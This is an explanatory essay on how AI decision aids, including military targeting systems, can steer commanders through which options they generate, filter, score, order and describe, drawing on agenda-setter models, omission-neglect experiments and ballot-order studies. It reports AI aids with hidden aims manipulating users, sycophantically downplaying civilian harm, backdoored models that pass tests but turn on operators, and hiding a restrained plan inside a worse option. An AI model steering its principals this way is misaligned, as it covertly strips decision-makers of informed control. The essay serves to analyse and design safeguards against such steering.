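# Safeguards against AI systems that steer decisions through the options they present

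## How can a list of options steer the person who chooses from it?

Many people with the authority to decide choose from options that others have prepared. A planning staff brings a general two or three plans, and a hospital team tells a patient which treatments are available. Whoever draws up the list has some influence over the result, even without a vote. Political scientists call this influence agenda control, and psychologists have studied how a list's order and wording change what people pick. AI systems now draw up such lists too, including some for military headquarters, and these systems may be faulty or may pursue aims of their own.

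The *aid* is the system or person that prepares the options, and the *chooser* is the person who makes the decision and answers for it. The *option set* is what the chooser sees, usually a small part of what is feasible. Soldiers call each option a *course of action*, a candidate plan for a commander to accept or reject.

### How an option reaches the list

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how a targeting team might use such a system. The system combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs available platforms with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only what is already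 in the area, and the revised plan involves a munition with a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

Each plan passes through five steps before the commander sees it, and any of them can bias the result, though none has to.

A plan can appear on the list only if the system generates it. Here the analyst asked for strikes, so the system offered strikes and left out following the target until it reached open ground. The analyst's request narrowed the options in this case, but a system can also narrow them by itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a model rewarded in training for decisions "coherent with existing doctrine", which may then do badly against an enemy who fights irregularly. Presumably it would also propose few plans that no manual describes.

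*Filtering* removes candidates that look infeasible or too dangerous and cuts the rest to a number a person can read. Filters include a rule that plans use only assets on station, a ceiling on expected civilian deaths, and a rule that the screen shows only the best three plans. Lowering a ceiling slightly can remove a plan altogether.

*Scoring* assigns numbers to the remaining options. It requires criteria for judging them and weights that set how much each criterion counts. Suppose plan A earns 9 out of 10 for speed and 4 for civilian safety, while plan B earns 5 and 8. With equal weights they tie at 6.5. If speed counts for 60 percent, A wins by 7.0 to 6.2; if it counts for 40 percent, B wins by 6.8 to 6.0. The choice of weights can therefore change the winner without any error in the arithmetic. The scores themselves can also be wrong, as when a system learns to rank low-value targets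 highly because they are easy to confirm.

The *ordering* of the list can also steer the chooser, who may favour the first option just because it comes first. Researchers call this an order effect. Finally, the *description* of the options can steer the chooser through its wording, its colours, and the choice of which figures go in the headline and which in an annex. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry here about sycophancy, the habit of language models of telling users what they would like to hear. Their example is a system that plays down civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. If the chooser can talk to the aid, it keeps describing the options throughout the conversation.

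The commander keeps the final say throughout.

### Omission, presentation and the two kinds of aid

*Omission* happens during generation and filtering, when a feasible option never reaches the option set. *Presentation* covers ordering, description, grouping and emphasis. Scoring is part of presentation if the chooser still sees the low-scoring plans, but it becomes a filter if the score is used to decide which plans the chooser sees. The distinction matters because a remedy for one may do nothing about the other. Shuffling the list doesn't restore a missing plan, and every description in a complete list can still be slanted.

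A list of options harms the chooser when it leaves out a plan they would have preferred to every plan shown. Leaving plans out is not a fault in itself, because there can be thousands of feasible plans, and a list that showed them all would be useless.

The reason the list came out as it did also matters. A *flawed* aid makes unintended errors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has described how this happens in military decision support. Data about combat is scarce, enemy deception and the availability of sensors skew the data that exists, and a system may fail in any setting that differs much from its training data. Language models also state wrong answers confidently, and automation bias leads people to over-rely on a suggestion because a machine made it.

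A *self-interested* aid is one whose selection serves an aim the chooser does not share. The machine need not care about anything for the term to apply. An enemy may have corrupted the training data, or tampered with the model so that it behaves well in tests but acts against its operators when some trigger appears. Training may also have given the model an objective slightly different from the intended one, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways class as misalignment. This last case is borderline, because no designer meant the system to favour easy targets, yet its selections still serve an aim the commander does not share.

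This difference matters for safeguards because a capable self-interested aid may respond to a check by selecting different options. A flawed aid keeps making the same mistakes, so a check has a fair chance of finding them.

### What control of the list is worth

The standard way to measure this influence comes from a model of school budgets. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes an official, the "setter", who wants the largest budget that voters will pass and who alone can make proposals. Voters can only accept or reject a proposal. If they reject it, a fallback that the law has fixed in advance takes effect, such as last year's budget or no money at all.

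The same reasoning applies to a commander who must decide how much force to commit, on a scale from 0 to 100. The commander's ideal is 40, and doing nothing leaves the level at 10. The aid selects options solely to get the largest commitment the commander will approve. In this simplified example, the commander dislikes too much force exactly as much as too little, so only the distance from 40 matters.

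If the aid offers a single plan, the commander compares it with doing nothing, which is 30 away from the ideal. Any plan no more than 30 above the ideal is at least as good. The largest acceptable plan is therefore 40 + 30 = 70, or in general

largest acceptable plan = 2 × ideal − fallback.

At 70 the commander is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that a tie goes to the proposal. An aid could avoid relying on this assumption by offering 69. The commander has freely approved a plan that he or she considers no better than doing nothing, and the whole benefit of acting has gone to the aid's aim.

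If someone outside the aid's control adds one option at 45, no plan above 45 will be chosen, because the new option is 5 from the ideal and those plans are all farther away.

| What the chooser can have instead of the aid's plan | Most the aid can get |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing, which means 0 | 80 |
| Doing nothing, which means 10 | 70 |
| Doing nothing (10), or an independent option at 20 | 60 |
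| Doing nothing (10), or an independent option at 35 | 45 |
| Doing nothing (10), or an independent option at 45 | 45 |

The independent option reduces the aid's reach as long as it is closer to the ideal than doing nothing is. Even a poor plan at 20 reduces it by ten points, whether or not anyone chooses it, but a plan at 75 would be too far from the ideal to have any effect.

A longer list does not help the commander. If the aid offers plans at 70, 85 and 95, the commander looks over all three and picks 70. The larger two may even serve as decoys, options included to make another look better.

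Romer and Rosenthal attributed the agenda setter's power to "barriers to entry", meaning that nobody else can put an alternative on the ballot. They also showed that this power grows as the fallback gets worse. In their example, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the loss of the old bridge as a cost, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on how good the old one was. But under a controlled agenda, the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get voters to approve. Romer and Rosenthal also concluded that a seemingly strict budget reform, which returns an agency's budget to zero unless legislators renew it, may strengthen the agency's bargaining position if people cannot do without its service.

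In their model, the law fixes the fallback and the setter cannot change it. An AI aid may be in a stronger position, because the commander may also rely on it to learn what happens if nobody acts. Suppose the true fallback is 10 and the aid describes it as 0. The commander will now accept 80, which is 40 from the ideal and therefore worse than the true fallback, which is only 30 away. An accurate description would prevent this, because a chooser who knows their own preferences would reject any option worse than inaction, though they could still lose the benefit of acting. A slanted description of inaction thus adds to what the aid gains by keeping rival plans off the list.

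Some field evidence supports the role of the fallback. Before 1987, Oregon school districts that lost a budget vote often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed them at least the previous year's sum. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Two of the researchers had invented the model, but the change in the law was a reasonable test of it.

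The model simplifies by assuming that the setter knows exactly what the voters want, that nothing is uncertain, and that there is only one vote. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, conceded that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The size of the effect also depends on details. For example, if the commander minds excess force twice as much as a shortfall, the limit drops from 70 to 55. An aid that misjudges the commander's ideal may propose too much and have the proposal rejected, so a cautious aid would propose less than the formula allows. An aid with a long record of one commander's decisions would need less caution.

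Voters fare worse when the setter can call more than one vote. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) let the setter make a series of proposals, each based on the outcome of the earlier votes. The voters look ahead, and the setter cannot commit to future proposals, yet she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default. The result requires a group whose members disagree, so that the setter can always find a majority for the next step. A committee may therefore be more exposed to this kind of steering than a lone commander who can refuse every change.

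Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition among several setters would bring the outcome back to what the median voter wants or leave some of the monopoly power in place.

### Steering through conversation

In the model, the commander's ideal stays at 40 whatever the aid does. People's preferences are less firm, and an aid that can talk may be able to move the ideal itself. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 233 people (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 2025). About half faced purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and the others faced emotional troubles, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each person worked through three scenarios, each with four fixed options, of which one was the best and three were harmful in different ways. The harmful purchases included a product that did not exist and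 one with a low initial price and costly subscription fees.

Participants rated the four options, talked with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had the participant's scores on a short personality test. The neutral agent was instructed to serve the user. A second agent had a hidden aim. Under its instructions, it would earn 100 points if the user came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and none for the best option. A third agent had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt and false urgency.

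The researchers counted a shift as harmful when someone moved from the best option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. The figures are shares of all the scenarios people completed with each agent.

| Agent | Purchases: harmful shift | Purchases: shift to the best option | Emotional: harmful shift | Emotional: shift to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
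| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim plus tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

Giving the agent a hidden aim roughly doubled harmful shifts in purchasing decisions and more than tripled them in emotional decisions. Adding the catalogue of tactics had no measurable further effect on either figure, so a person could steer others this way just by instructing the agent, without expertise in persuasion. Few participants seem to have noticed. Among those who discussed purchases with the agent that had only a hidden aim, 86.8 percent called it helpful, and 13.2 percent mentioned, without being asked, some sign that it was trying to influence them. The agent was easier to spot when it also had the tactics, with 28.9 percent of that group noticing something.

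The design also isolates the effect of what the agent said about the options. Every participant saw the same four options, including the best one, and the platform shuffled their order, so neither omission nor position can explain the result. An aid that also chose which four to show would have had another way to steer people, but the trial did not test how much that would add.

These numbers may not apply to a headquarters. The purchases were hypothetical, and the participants had nothing to lose, were not professionals working in their own field, and had no colleagues at hand to disagree with the agent. Even the neutral agent's users made harmful shifts in more than a quarter of the purchase scenarios, which Sabour and colleagues attribute partly to biases in the underlying model. The comparison between agents is more reliable than any single percentage.

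### Military systems in 2026

The best-known military decision aid is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes its display. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in live satellite or drone video. The user can select it, view nearby strike assets and compare them by constraints such as time to strike. NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version had reached full operational capability, and some 550 people have used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

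Other systems come closer to writing the list themselves. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. US Army researchers are experimenting with COA-GPT, a testbed in which AI helps soldiers draft whole courses of action. Officers can direct it by drawing on a shared map, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

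American forces probably used AI in the 2026 war with Iran, though outsiders know little about its exact role. Sources told CBS News in March that AI programs, including one from Anthropic, were likely being used there. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* discussed claims that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a pace humans could not match unaided, but warned that much of the public discussion had misunderstood what the AI did.

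The Pentagon responds to worries about control by saying that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Critics reply that this control comes too late. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that recommend targets or rank courses of action. Witnesses also told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

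The argument also applies outside war. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) writes about careers, welfare and credit, where a system may turn need into a predicted cost and merit into a score before anyone makes a decision. People then do not face a "neutral menu awaiting choice", and Ji adds that this problem can arise even when they have many options.

The critics seem right that a list can steer the person who chooses from it. In the worked example the commander made every decision and still ended up at 70, so a promise that commanders decide does not rule out steering. The critics offer less evidence of how often this happens. Rosen and Anderson-Samways rely on failures seen in experiments with advanced models that "could plausibly" carry over to military use, and they cite no operation in which a list misled a commander. Human staffs also leave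 plans out and favour their own ideas, and an AI aid might well produce plans that a tired staff would have missed.

The effect then depends largely on whether the chooser has another source of options. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Those systems may not have proposed plans, but a headquarters that gets both its picture of the battlefield and its options from one product has fewer places to find an independent option at 45.

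## Why is a missing option harder to notice than a slanted description?

A commander whose only source of options is the aid can still look for faults in its list, but a slanted description is much easier to find than a missing option. Suppose the aid describes a strike as low-risk. A military lawyer who has a reason to check that claim can compare it with the munition's blast radius or with the harm estimates for the other plans, without having to think of anything new. Now suppose the aid leaves out the plan of following the target until it reaches open ground. Every sentence on the screen may be true, and the figures may all be consistent. To notice the omission, someone has to think of following the target, and the aid was meant to save people that kind of work.

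Remedies for bad decisions also tend to start from the options presented. Ji makes this point about research on recourse, the ways people can reverse an algorithm's unfavourable decision about them. Researchers can tell a rejected applicant what to change to get the loan, but they usually take the loan as the goal and don't examine how it came to be the one on offer.

### The car that would not start

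Psychologists have measured how badly people allow for what a list leaves out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that the three had published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and divided them among the branches.

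Two other groups of students saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably did not cover all the possibilities. Students who allowed fully for the cuts would have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems", but most of that share went to the branches they could still see.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches cut | "All other" on the full tree | "All other" on the pruned tree | "All other" with full allowance for the cuts |
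|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students in the top row adjusted their estimates by about a sixth of what they should have. They blamed the battery for 43 percent of failures, while students who saw the full tree blamed it for 26 percent, although both groups had the same information about batteries.

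The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, yet Slovic and colleagues called them almost as insensitive to the cuts as lay people. They did slightly better than that description suggests, accounting for about 40 percent of the missing share and overlooking the rest. The exact figure is uncertain because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, Ofir likewise found that people who knew the subject better were less biased but did not adjust completely.

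The benchmark in the last column comes from the answers of other people who saw the full tree. Nobody counted real breakdowns, so the experiment shows that people's answers depend on the list, but not which answers were right. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. If the same holds for plans, a short list of risks would make a plan look safer.

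Researchers disagree about the cause. Slovic and colleagues attributed it to availability, the habit of judging things likely when they come easily to mind, so people give too little thought to a branch they can't see. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. Each share starts at about 14 percent with seven branches and 25 percent with four, so the estimate for "all other problems" should grow by a factor of 1.75. It grew by a factor of 1.8 among the students in the top row, close to that prediction, but by 2.9 in the other student group and 3.6 among the mechanics, so those two groups must have adjusted for something else as well. Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found that this bias shrinks as people know more about a subject, though even top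 experts in decision analysis showed it.

The effect of categories on probability judgements has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated a related set of 2003 experiments online with 603 Americans. They found the effect again in several scenarios, though it was weaker, and called the replication mostly successful. However, FORRT's entry in an atlas of replications, *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, records the outcome as mixed.

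If availability is the cause, reminding people of a missing branch should correct much of the error. If people instead start from equal shares, how the list is grouped matters too, and an aid could make an idea seem minor by merging it into another row.

Judging why cars break down is a different task from choosing a plan, but a commander is probably even more likely to overlook what is missing. Everyone in the experiment saw a line marked "all other problems", while a list of courses of action rarely includes a line for all other plans.

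### What makes people notice a gap

Consumer researchers use the term *omission neglect* for people's insensitivity to missing information. They have mostly studied missing facts about a product rather than missing products, so their findings apply to missing options only by analogy.

In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (2003), Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues gave 98 business students three favourable facts about a car, such as its reliability. Some students then divided 100 percentage points of importance among those three attributes and "all other attributes", while the rest divided them among nine named attributes, including those three, and "all other attributes". The three attributes each student had read about received 80.8 percent of the weight on the short list and 34.7 percent on the long one. Equal shares would have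 given 75 and 30 percent, so the results fit Fox and Clemen's explanation. The students with the short list also liked the car more, rating it 1.65 on a scale from −4 to +4, compared with 0.31 for the others.

The students seem to have taken their standards from the description. A commander who reads about the speed and cost of five plans, with no mention of civilian harm, might come to care less about harm as well as knowing less about it.

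Knowledge of the subject gives some protection. In another of the experiments, 171 students read four comments about a bicycle and then listed the features that matter most in bicycles generally. On average they named 2.25 of the features they had read about and 1.23 of four other features shown only to other students. Among the 18 students who knew most about bicycles, the difference was too small to be reliable. Comparison also helped. Students rated a car with three good points 1.29 when they saw it alone, but 0.66 when they saw it beside a second car described on six other points. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014) found in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* that people also notice missing information more readily when they think concretely than when they think abstractly.

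The protection that knowledge gives can fade quickly. In *The benefits of deciding now and not later*, Hernandez, Costa Filho and colleagues (2023) had students read a guide to eight important features of air conditioners. The students then chose between two models or put off the choice to collect more information. The descriptions of the models covered four features, none of them in the guide. Some students chose right after reading the guide and others a week later, while a control group never saw it.

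| When the student chose | Weight given to "all other attributes" | Confidence (1 to 9) | Put off the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the guide | 20.2% | 5.18 | 49.2% |
| One week after the guide | 14.2% | 6.87 | 29.8% |
| No guide | 14.8% | 5.80 | 45.9% |

After a week, the students who had read the guide noticed no more than those who had never seen it, and they were more confident. Nearly half of those assigned to wait a week did not come back, which weakens the comparison somewhat, though Hernandez and colleagues found no demographic differences between them and those who returned. They got similar results in an earlier study of cable television plans. An officer who studied the range of possible responses at staff college years ago may be in the same position as the one-week group. If so, a short refresher just before the list appears would help more than the old course.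 No one seems to have tried this with officers.

Noticing that information is missing does not always help. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026), in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge*, describe how people who notice a gap often fill it with a guess, which then feels like knowledge and makes them more confident.

### Why suspicion does not force the aid to disclose

A well-known argument in economics, called *unravelling*, suggests that none of this should matter much, because a suspicious audience can force people to reveal what they know. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

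Suppose every plan has a safety rating from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest and each rating equally common. The aid tries to make the commander think well of its plan. It can show the rating or leave the space blank, but it cannot fake a rating. The commander knows all this.

1. If every aid left the space blank, the commander would assume the average, which is 3. An aid whose plan rates 4 or 5 would therefore show its rating.
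2. A blank now means 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. An aid with a 3 does better by showing it.
3. A blank now means 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so an aid with a 2 shows it as well.
4. Only plans rated 1 are left, and the commander reads every blank as a 1.

The commander learns everything without any power to compel disclosure. In practice, people withhold a lot. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites firms that hold back valuable information, defendants who stay silent and politicians who do not publish old tax returns, even though audiences often take silence as a bad sign.

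One reason is that people are not suspicious enough of missing information. *Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should*, an article on the website of the researcher Sunita Sah, describes experiments in which people were far too forgiving of sellers who deliberately withheld information. Players in laboratory versions of the disclosure game become harder to fool if the experimenter tells them after each round what the other side was hiding, but a commander seldom gets that kind of feedback.

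The argument can also fail even when everyone reasons perfectly. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not change the firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, investors cannot be sure that the manager has the information, so they cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to disclose.

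The same thing happens with the safety ratings. Suppose that half the time the aid has no rating, because nobody ran the analysis, and that it cannot prove this. Plans without a rating average 3. If aids with a 1 or a 2 also leave the space blank, the average plan behind a blank is

(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.6.

An aid with a 3 still gains by showing the rating, but an aid with a 1 or a 2 does better to withhold it, so the unravelling stops there. If the aid lacks a rating only one time in ten, the average rating behind a blank drops to about 1.7, and the aid hides only ratings of 1. The commander can therefore gain a good deal by insisting that someone run the analysis every time.

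According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, another innocent reason for silence is that the sender may not know what the receiver wants to hear. An aid trained to please might leave out both the mildest and the harshest plan because it cannot predict which would annoy the commander.

In all of these cases, the commander can see the blank. A missing plan has no row in the table, so the unravelling argument fails at its first step. That step requires the commander to think less of the aid for omitting a particular plan, but the commander does not know that the plan exists, and the aid therefore loses nothing by leaving it out.

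Distrusting all lists is a poor substitute for noticing what a particular list omits. It counts against an aid that has shown every good plan as much as against one that has hidden the best, so neither gains by showing more. An honest aid also cannot easily show that it has hidden nothing. It can support a safety rating by producing the calculation, but usually no calculation can prove that there is no better plan.

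A headquarters can make some missing options easier to notice by using a form with a row for each kind of option that every list must include. If the form has a row for waiting and another for the least forceful plan that might work, a blank in either row may prompt readers to ask why. This works only for the kinds of plan that the form's designers thought of.

### Three ways for a plan to go missing

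The chances of finding a missing plan later depend on how it went missing.

Sometimes an option is missing because the system never generated it. No file contains the plan, so the only evidence is indirect, such as the wording of the request, the constraints and the training material. An investigator can change the request and run the system again. If asking for "options that do not involve a strike" produces a good plan at once, the original request was probably too narrow. A second, independent generator might also produce the missing option.

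Human experts also miss things in this way, but when they miss a danger, they may find out when something goes wrong. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. Engineers had designed the systems to be independent but had not kept their electrical cables apart. The fire exposed what the analysis had left out. No such event exposes a missing option, because people don't see the results of a plan they never carried out.

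In other cases the system generated the plan and a filter removed it. The plan existed at least briefly as text or data, so the software can log it with its score and the rule that excluded it. Many programs could also discard it as soon as the top three are displayed. In a language model, the distinction between filtering a plan and never generating it is unclear, because the model may drop an idea before it writes anything that a log could capture.

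A system can also remove a plan from the options by combining it with something worse. In the earlier example, the commander's ideal level of force is 40, and doing nothing counts as 10. The system has generated a plan at 45, but it adds a strike on nearby air defences, which brings the total to 72, and lists the result as the "limited option" beside a main plan at 69. The commander approves the main plan because it is 29 away from the ideal, while doing nothing is 30 away and the "limited option" is 32 away.

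This kind of omission may be the hardest to catch, even though part of the plan remains in the list. A reviewer who checks whether the list includes a limited option will find one. The commander may also remember considering and rejecting restraint, and so be less likely to look for it again. Anyone who kept the candidates from before the merger could compare them with the final list and see the change. Without those candidates, a reviewer has to work out whether each option has a better version, which again means thinking up that version.

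Merging is often innocent. Two plans that differ only in their take-off time should probably share a row.

### Every useful list leaves things out

A strike with four possible aircraft, five munitions, six start times and ten routes can be planned in 1,200 ways. A decision aid that shows three of these plans leaves out 1,197. Most of those are slightly worse versions of a plan on the list, so an auditor who finds that a feasible plan was left out hasn't yet found a fault.

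Careful people also leave gaps in the documents they write. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough to operate. A message on the System Safety mailing list, in a thread titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, cites a 2006 review by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, who found omitted evidence in all three safety cases they studied, including one for the Opalinus Clay nuclear waste repository. It is unlikely that all three teams were trying to mislead anyone.

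Harmful omissions are stronger evidence that an aid is biased when most of them lean in the same direction. Suppose reviewers examine many past lists and find 20 that left out a plan the commander would have preferred. In 17 of the 20, the missing plan used less force than any plan on the list. If the aid were equally likely to leave out a plan with less force or one with more, at least 17 of the 20 missing plans would use less force in about one of every 780 such reviews.

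The reviewers would then have good evidence of a slant, but they would not know where it came from. A hidden aim could produce the pattern, but so could training data full of strikes or a filter that someone set up for sensible reasons. The reviewers may also have a slant of their own, for example if they find gentle plans easier to think of than harsh ones. And they can count only the better plans they thought of themselves, so an audit of omissions depends on the same independent supply of options that the commander lacked.

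## Does shuffling the order of options remove its influence?

Shuffling is among the easiest safeguards to apply because a clerk or a few lines of code can put the aid's plans in random order without understanding them, whereas finding a missing plan takes someone who can think of it. Shuffling deals only with the order effect and leaves omissions, slanted descriptions and decoys unchanged, which is why the agents in the trial by Sabour and colleagues could steer people even though the platform had shuffled the options.

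### Reading favours the first option and listening favours the last

People often take the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, a habit the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. Someone who reads a list from the top and stops at the first acceptable entry will favour the early entries, which researchers call a primacy effect. People who hear a list read aloud favour the later entries instead, which is called a recency effect. Each new option interrupts their thoughts about the one before, and the last is still fresh when they answer.

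The 1984 General Social Survey, a national poll of American adults, tested the effect of order in a written list. Interviewers showed people a card with 13 qualities a child might have and asked which three were the most desirable. About two-thirds saw the standard card, and the rest saw the same list in reverse. When good manners came first, on the standard card, 26.4 percent picked it. When it came last, only 10.1 percent did, and it dropped from the fifth most popular quality to the eleventh. Support for honesty fell from 65.7 to 48.4 percent when it moved from third on the list to eleventh, but it was still the most popular choice on both cards.

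*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls. In each experiment, respondents heard two answers, and half heard them in reverse order. On average, respondents chose an answer 2.19 percentage points more often when it came last. About 19 percent of the experiments showed a statistically significant advantage for the last answer, and fewer than 2 percent showed one for the first. The shift was larger when the question was hard to follow or came late in the interview.

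If the same is true in headquarters, an aid could steer a commander toward a plan by listing it first on a screen or presenting it last in a spoken briefing.

### Evidence from ballots

Elections offer better evidence than polls because the choices are real and some places vary the order of names across ballots.

In its 1998 Democratic primary, New York City changed the order of candidates' names from precinct to precinct, so each candidate came first in about the same number of precincts. Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, added up the votes for each ballot position, regardless of candidate. In the four-candidate race for governor, each position would have received 25 percent if order had no effect, but the first position received 27.3 percent. Being listed first helped candidates in 71 of the 79 contests. The advantage was about 2 points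 in the statewide races and almost 4 in contests for local party posts, which few voters follow.

In seven contests, the advantage of being listed first exceeded the winner's margin. Anthony Weiner won a nomination for Congress by 1.1 points, while being listed first was worth an estimated 2.1 points. Koppell and Steen thought his closest rival, Melinda Katz, would probably have won if she had been listed first on every ballot. They began the research to support a relative's lawsuit against New York State's ballot rules, but their method is simple enough for anyone to check.

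California has used an "alphabet lottery" since 1975. Officials draw the 26 letters in random order, and this sets the order of names in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each district after that, the top name moves to the bottom. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) covers 473 candidates in statewide races from 1978 to 2002. The table gives the average gain from being listed first, in percentage points.

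| Candidate | General election | Primary |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

Major-party candidates gained no measurable advantage from being listed first in general elections, where voters can also go by party label. Being listed first helped all candidates in primaries, where they share a party label. Ho and Imai estimated that order might have changed the winner in as many as 12 percent of the primaries they studied.

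Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen (2005), in *How Much is Enough?*, examined eight statewide races in California's 1998 general election and found little systematic benefit from being listed first. The effects they found were mostly small and favoured the last name about as often as the first. Two of the three had worked for the city of Compton in a lawsuit over ballot order.

Ho and Imai also explained what was wrong with one famous estimate. In 2000, George W. Bush's vote share in California was more than nine points higher in districts that listed him first than in those that listed him last. But the districts that listed him first also had more registered Republicans. When first place was compared with all other positions combined, the gain was only about one point, which could easily be chance. The larger figure still circulates, for example in the Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order*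 (2025), a guide for election officials.

Researchers still dispute whether name order affects famous races. In *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire*, MacInnis, Miller and colleagues (2021) found that 86 percent of 84 tests pointed toward an advantage for names listed first. In the 2016 presidential race, being listed first gained Donald Trump 1.7 points and Hillary Clinton 1.5. They also argued that Ho and Imai's data contained entry errors and that the analysis should have adjusted for party registration. Campaign funds of two New Hampshire politicians, one of them a co-author, paid for part of this work. A study they review found that every candidate in the 2014 Texas primaries did better when listed first, by 5.3 points on average.

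Both camps expect order to matter most when voters know little about the candidates. A commander with a staff and a lawyer is probably well informed, like a voter in a well-known race, so order may have only a small effect. However, MacInnis and colleagues suggest that order can also sway well-informed people when the arguments for each side are nearly balanced. The plans on a commander's shortlist are often close in merit because the staff has already rejected the bad ones.

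### The difference between a lottery and a rotation

If a single random draw sets the order for every ballot, each candidate has an equal chance of the top place before the draw, but whoever is drawn first has the advantage on every ballot. Rotation gives each candidate the top place on an equal share of ballots, so the advantages roughly cancel. Miller (2010) notes in *Election by Lottery* that California rotates names in statewide races but not in local ones.

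The local races therefore show how much influence order keeps after a single random draw. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) analyzed 29,076 of these races, held between 1995 and 2021. Candidates listed first won 33 percent of the vote on average, and the others won 22.9 percent. Most of that gap arises because a larger proportion of candidates are listed first in races with few candidates, where everyone's share is higher. After adjusting for the number of candidates, being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 points of vote share and raised the chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 points. The gain in votes was larger for non-white candidates (1.9 points) than for white ones (1.2), and too small to detect in races for mayor. Some people hold office because of the order in which the letters were drawn, even though nobody rigged the elections.

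Rotation makes it hard for officials to print a sample ballot that matches what every voter will see, and Alvarez and colleagues worry about confusion. They think the evidence justifies a legislature choosing rotation, but not a court imposing it.

Correcting for order after the vote is even harder, because even a well-measured average effect does not show which voters were swayed. When the loser of Compton's 2001 election for mayor complained that the clerk had ordered the candidates by the wrong random alphabet, a trial court moved some of the winner's votes to the loser and reversed the result. An appeal court restored the winner.

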